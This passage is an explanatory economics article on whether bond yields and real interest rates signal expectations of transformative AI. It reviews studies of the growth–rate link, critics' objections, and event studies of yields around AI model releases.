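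Halperin and Mazlish also found that changes in long-term growth forecasts have little relationship with later investment or GDP, while changes in forecasts for the next couple of years have a strong one. They suggest that professional forecasters may not represent the people who make economic decisions, or that those people don't act much on their long-term beliefs. Either explanation would be a problem for the interest-rate argument, which depends on people saving less today because they expect to be rich in ten or twenty years.

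### Why earlier studies found so little

Most earlier research did not find the link that the Ramsey rule predicts. Andrews and Farboodi list five studies from 2013 to 2024 with modest or negative results. They attribute the difference from Chow and colleagues' findings to the earlier studies' use of shorter-term interest rates, different measures of expected inflation, or both. Chow and colleagues give the same explanation, but it fits some of the studies better than others.

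This reply works best against Hamilton, Harris and colleagues (2016), who studied the real federal funds rate, the rate at which American banks lend to each other overnight. Using data from many countries going back to the 19th century, they found that its relationship with trend growth was "much more tenuous than widely believed". Monetary policy can easily hide the link between growth and a rate this short. The reply is incomplete, though, because Hamilton and colleagues were trying to look past the same short-run effects to find the rate consistent with full employment and stable inflation over the medium term.

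In *Why so low for so long?* (2019), Borio, Disyatat and colleagues examined 19 countries since 1870. They found some of the relationships that standard theory predicts, particularly in the last 30 years, but these did not hold over the full period. Lasting shifts in real rates coincided instead with changes in monetary regime, such as the end of the gold standard. In their *Online Appendix to “Why So Low for So Long?”* (2022), they left out inequality and life expectancy to include more countries, and got roughly the same results.

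Chow and colleagues object that this research estimates expected inflation from past inflation. The objection is strongest around a change of monetary regime, when past inflation predicts future inflation least well. Some of the shifts that Borio and colleagues found could therefore be errors in measuring real rates. But the two results are compatible, because the Consensus surveys start in 1989 and so fall almost entirely within the period in which Borio and colleagues also found some support for the theory. The two groups disagree about whether the last few decades are typical, which surveys from those decades alone can't show.

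The reply about horizons does not work against Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing (2022), who used long-maturity rates over several centuries. They found that real rates and output growth were negatively correlated, except in the late 20th century. Real rates in their data also follow a steady downward trend, averaging about 1.6 basis points a year, and return to it after shocks.

That downward trend could hide a real effect of growth. Between 1800 and 2000, growth per person in rich countries rose from close to zero to about 2% a year. At a coefficient of 0.53, this should have raised real rates by about one percentage point, while the trend would have lowered them by about three over the same period. The data would therefore show faster growth alongside lower rates even if the Ramsey rule worked as Chow and colleagues believe. The weakness of this defence is that some other force, perhaps safer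 governments or more patient people, must have outweighed the effect of the largest acceleration of growth in history. The acceleration that Chow and colleagues have in mind for AI would be much larger still, so the same force probably couldn't hide its effect on rates.

Nobody has yet shown how much of the disagreement comes from measurement. Chow and colleagues used a different interest rate, inflation forecast, period and set of countries from earlier studies, and replaced realised growth with expected growth. They could isolate the effect of the inflation forecast by rerunning their regressions with forecasts based only on past inflation. If the coefficients shrank sharply, their explanation of the earlier results would be convincing. If not, the difference would more likely come from the period or the horizon. The 2023 draft does not include this comparison.

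### How much of the fall in real rates came from growth?

Economists usually attribute part of the long decline in real rates to slower growth. Christensen and Rudebusch summarise a 2025 model by Lukasz Rachel in which slower productivity growth, slower population growth and longer retirements all lowered the natural rate after 1990. A separate decomposition of American data, which also uses growth forecasts, finds that 35% of the decline came from investors discounting the future less, for reasons unrelated to growth or risk. Growth and risk together account for the remaining two thirds or so.

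These estimates give growth a large role, but they aren't independent evidence that it has one. A model like Rachel's is built so that saving responds to growth, so its estimate of growth's contribution is valid only if saving actually responds that way.

Chow and colleagues' own regressions suggest a smaller role for growth forecasts. In their data on five-year changes, inflation-linked yields fell by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points every five years even when growth forecasts did not change. Over 20 years, that adds up to a decline of about 1.4 points that growth forecasts do not explain, although the oversized deduction for default may have exaggerated it.

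## Can bond yields be read as a forecast of transformative AI?

Reading bond yields as a forecast of transformative AI means extending the link between real rates and growth far beyond the data. It also requires that people who expect transformative AI act on that belief strongly enough to move bond prices, which no regression on past growth can test. Critics have disputed both steps. The original post won one of the two first prizes in Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest, although the judges said they did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

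### Who would move the rate?

Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that an investor who is certain transformative AI will arrive in five years has little reason to bet on it, because by the time the bet pays off the investor will be dead or so rich that the winnings don't matter. The investor might spend more now, but even a billionaire can't spend enough to change the world's supply of savings. On this view, rates would rise only once tens of millions of ordinary savers expected transformative AI. Low rates would then reflect what the upper middle class thinks and be weak evidence of what experts know.

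Chow and colleagues think a bet on higher interest rates can pay off before transformative AI arrives. An investor who expects rates to rise can borrow long-term bonds, sell them, buy them back for less after rates rise, and spend the profit while money still matters. The critics answer that this works only if other investors change their minds before AI arrives.

The trade would have made money, because 30-year real yields rose enough between the end of 2022 and April 2026 to cut the price of a 30-year bond by about a fifth. But Halperin thinks the rise since the pandemic came mostly from central banks fighting inflation. If so, the trade would have succeeded mostly for a reason unrelated to AI. Its success shows that investors can make this bet, but not that believers in AI would push yields to the right level.

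Halperin also told the Future of Life Institute that markets correct errors less reliably when a trade takes years to pay off. Four years before an American presidential election, prediction markets often greatly overstate the chances of people who will never win, because betting against them ties up money until the election.

The second objection is that investors who expect transformative AI soon have too little money to move bond yields. They mostly buy shares in chip and cloud companies, which offer better returns, and a much larger pool of investors trades against them. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish replied that the best-informed traders have the strongest incentive to trade, and that a price can move with little trading if everyone learns the same news.

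Halperin has since told Benzell and Fradkin that an asset price is roughly "a wealth-weighted average of beliefs", perhaps adjusted for how much risk each investor will take. This helps the critics, because a small group could be right about AI without anyone being able to tell from yields. Suppose the owners of 5% of all wealth expect growth of 30% and everyone else expects 2%. The average is then 3.4% instead of 2%, which at the mean regression coefficient of 0.53 would raise the real rate by about 0.7 points, about as much as the ten-year real yield rose between June and December 2026.

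### When a dollar buys something new

In *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, a post that Marginal Revolution carried in January 2025, Decker objects that "economic growth" can mean either more of the goods people already have or goods that are better or new. Having more of the same goods makes an extra dollar less valuable in the future, but better or new goods can make it more valuable. In that case, people would save more, and interest rates could fall as AI arrives.

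Halperin calls this one of the two or three best arguments against his thesis. He credits the economist Philip Trammell with developing it, and repeats Trammell's example of a rider in Genghis Khan's horde, who could do little with extra money except buy another horse. Halperin first replies that past growth also brought new goods, and rates still rose with growth. The strength of that reply depends on the strength of the historical correlation, and Halperin knows of no definitive study of how much past growth came from new goods.

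His second reply is that people will be rich enough to buy the new goods without having saved for them. After ten years of 30% growth, average income would be almost 14 times as high. Someone who wants a life-extending treatment could probably pay for it out of that income, so an extra dollar saved today would add little. This seems right for people whose incomes rise with the economy, but someone who expects to lose their job to AI still has a good reason to save.

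### From forecast to "gut check"

Seth Benzell's first comment on the post was "This is so dumb." He had worked on models in which AI automates most jobs and rates stay low, either because the gains go to people with some scarce skill or because investment can draw on plentiful savings worldwide. Halperin won him over by pointing out that the argument covers only extinction or growth of around 30% a year. That narrow scope makes the argument easier to defend but less useful, since AI could automate most jobs without raising rates.

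Andrey Fradkin, Benzell's co-host, remained unconvinced. He thinks people would save as a precaution against the many outcomes between utopia and extinction, and that a few owners might capture most of the growth. He also doubts that rates would give early warning. By the time enough investors expected 30% growth, spending on data centres and energy might have reached 5% or 10% of GDP, and everyone would already know. Halperin replied that rates respond to expected growth, whereas wages would fall only once the technology existed. Both can be right, because rates could lead growth and still lag behind other evidence of AI progress.

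In his March 2026 interview with the Mercatus Center, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range. He described the argument as "a simple gut check" against growth of 10% or 30%, and said expectations of 5% growth would be hard to detect in interest rates. When Benzell pressed him for numbers, he said a rise of another percentage point would surprise and interest him. The ten-year real yield was about 1.8% at the time and has risen by more than a point since.

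Andrews and Farboodi's model can be used to estimate how high yields should be if investors think transformative AI is possible but far from certain. In the model, an extra dollar is worth nothing after human extinction or in an economy so rich that people can consume all they want. If there is a 10% chance that one of these outcomes arrives before a bond matures, the bond loses about 10% of its value, and its yield has to rise enough to make up for that loss over the life of the bond. The table applies this calculation to bonds that make a single payment at maturity and would otherwise yield 2%.

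| Chance of an extreme outcome before maturity | Rise in ten-year real yield | Rise in 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 3.0 points | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 7.3 points | 2.4 points |
| 90% | 26.4 points | 8.1 points |

These are upper limits for the growth scenario, because a dollar keeps some value even when the economy grows by 30% a year. They are much smaller than the rise of up to 28 percentage points that the regression coefficients imply, since that calculation treats 30% growth as certain and immediate. Current yields show that investors as a whole don't think transformative AI is likely within ten years, but if they gave it a 10% chance, the effect on yields would be too small to distinguish from ordinary movements in interest rates.

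Halperin puts higher odds on transformative AI than the market does. He told Benzell and Fradkin he saw a 10% to 15% chance of things "getting really crazy" before 2030, and a further 50% to 80% chance between 2035 and 2050. If all investors agreed with even the lower figures, the 30-year real yield could be about three percentage points higher. He bases his view mostly on research into AI and economic growth, and uses interest rates as an outside check.

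### Yields around model releases

The level of yields depends on too many things to isolate the effect of AI. Andrews and Farboodi therefore studied how yields changed around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors take transformative AI seriously and the Ramsey rule holds, impressive releases should push yields up.

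Treasury yields instead fell by an average of more than 10 basis points at some maturities, and the decline lasted about six weeks after a release. Yields on TIPS fell too. The declines began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because information leaked. Some outsiders get early access to models; the testing organisation METR, for example, had GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

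Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, to separate good news about the speed of AI progress from bad. The site's median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 of the releases and later around the time of the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases that brought good news.

Many other things moved bond markets in those years, so the authors mainly used a permutation test to estimate how often a fall this large would occur by chance. They replaced the real release dates with random trading days, keeping the same number in each year, and measured how yields changed around the fake dates. They did this 5,000 times. If 2% of the random draws produce a fall as large as the real one, the p-value is about 0.04, because the test doubles the figure to allow for equally unusual rises.

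This test assumes that release dates are random within each year, but laboratories may time their releases in response to each other. A stricter time-shift test keeps the real dates and slides the yield data backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. This preserves any clustering of releases but drops the last eight dates. The p-values in the table are corrected for testing many bonds at once. The windows run for 15 or 30 trading days on each side of a release.

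| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time-shift, 15 days | Time-shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with earlier forecasts | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with later forecasts | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

There is fairly strong evidence that yields fell over the shorter window, but weaker evidence that the fall lasts. The result does not depend on any single release, including GPT-4, which came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, but it loses statistical significance when some combinations of two or three dates are left out. At long maturities, the declines for the 17 releases remain with controls for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news, or with fake dates drawn from central bank meetings and inflation reports.

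Oddly, yields didn't rise around the 13 releases where progress disappointed. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that these releases weren't really bad news. On another Metaculus question, about whether human-level AI would arrive before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around those releases, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17. Nearly all of that difference comes from 2022 and 2023, after which forecasters were almost certain of the answer.

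### The same releases over three days

Christensen and Rudebusch object that windows of several weeks pick up too much unrelated news. They used three-day windows, from the day before an event to the day after, and added up the changes in their four estimates of r*, the natural rate. Their data cover 26 AI release dates up to September 2025.

All four estimates rose between their lows in 2020 or 2021 and September 2025, by an average of 1.16 percentage points. They fell by 23 to 35 basis points over the AI windows alone, and r* also fell around Federal Reserve meetings. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the overall rise. Most of the rise came on days with none of these events, and the authors call this a puzzle.

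The AI result is only marginally significant, and it is not fully independent confirmation because most of the dates and much of the bond data are the same. But it answers the most obvious objection to the longer windows. It also suggests that part of the fall was in expected real rates, since the r* estimates remove the term premium. Investors may learn about AI in other ways, such as from company earnings calls, and Christensen and Rudebusch acknowledge that their method would miss this. So AI could have contributed to the rise in yields since 2020, though there is no sign of this around the release dates.

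### Why would good AI news lower yields?

The simplest explanation keeps the Ramsey rule. In Andrews and Farboodi's basic model, people can insure against every risk, so one average consumer can represent the whole economy. With θ = 2, the model implies that the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of extinction or extreme abundance by 0.098 points. In either case, yields could still be read as a forecast, but it would be that AI progress makes transformative growth, or disaster, less likely.

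The totals are hard to believe. Over 30 releases, expected growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points, which is most of the normal growth rate of American consumption. With θ = 0.53, the average of Chow and colleagues' coefficients for changes, it would have fallen by 5.5 points. The other reading requires the yearly chance of an extreme outcome to have fallen by 2.93 points. Unless that chance recovered between releases, investors in late 2022 must have thought there was at least a one-in-four chance of extinction or extreme abundance in the decade starting ten years later.

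Andrews and Farboodi can also rule out a change in the chance that money becomes worthless as the only cause. Such a change should move the prices of ordinary Treasuries and TIPS that mature on the same day in the same proportion. The ratio of their prices moved around releases, so something else must have changed too.

Yields could also fall for other reasons even if investors expect faster growth. Caleb Maresca of New York University has a model in which the reason is inequality, and Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reports his results. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the risk-free rate falls to nearly zero. The equity premium, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares, rises from 6% to more than 20%.

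In Maresca's model, the gains from AI can go to people who own risky assets, while other people set the price of safe bonds. If the people who price bonds expect their consumption to fall by 1% a year, then with θ = 1 and ρ = 1% the Ramsey rule implies a real rate of zero, however fast the economy grows. The rule still holds for them, but yields no longer forecast total growth. This is a serious problem for reading yields as a forecast of transformative AI, because AI that produced explosive growth might also make the gains very unequal.

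In Ricardo Caballero's 2026 model, as Andrews and Farboodi describe it, faster growth also doesn't have to come with higher interest rates, even if nobody becomes poorer. AI raises the wealth of rich households, which save a larger share as they get richer. Their extra saving pushes interest rates down, and low rates support high share prices and more investment in AI.

Both explanations involve gains for the owners of capital, so share prices should rise around the same releases. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear response in either the S&P 500 or Nvidia's shares. The lack of a clear response counts somewhat against both explanations, though share prices are volatile enough to hide a modest gain. Daniel Björkegren's results count in their favor. He found that yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. That would make sense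 if investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, though other reasons are possible.

Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron propose a different cause. Faster growth would raise tax revenue and make American government debt safer, so investors would accept a lower yield. The true risk-free rate could still follow the Ramsey rule, but Treasury yields would be a distorted measure of it. If this were the main cause, the price of insurance against an American default should fall around releases. Andrews and Farboodi found no consistent movement in five-year credit default swaps, even though five-year bond yields fell. The decline in r* is also evidence against the proposal as a full explanation, because Christensen and Rudebusch read it as affecting the term premium and the extra price investors pay for the convenience of Treasuries, not r* itself.

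### High expected growth with ordinary yields

AI companies are investing as if they expect a boom. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) start from the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025 and is forecast to reach about $755 billion in 2026. They find that productivity in the AI sector would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7 for that spending to break even. Allowing for possible further booms, they estimate expected long-term growth of about 7% a year, with a great deal of risk.

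In their model this raises the risk-free rate by only about half a percentage point. With θ = 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 7% would by itself add five points, but the uncertainty leads people to save more as a precaution, which cancels most of the increase. The equity premium rises by about three points instead. Precautionary saving is already part of Chow and colleagues' theory, so the link between growth and rates still holds, but anyone inferring expected growth from yields would also have to know how uncertain investors are.

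The 7% could be too high if companies are overinvesting, as they have in earlier technology booms, or if the people who run them are more optimistic than the people who buy bonds. Andrews and Farboodi also found that changes in uncertainty explained little of the fall in yields around releases, although their finding concerns the effect of individual releases, not the total level of uncertainty. If Wachter and Wachter are right, investors could already expect faster sustained growth than the United States has ever had, with real yields close to where they are now.
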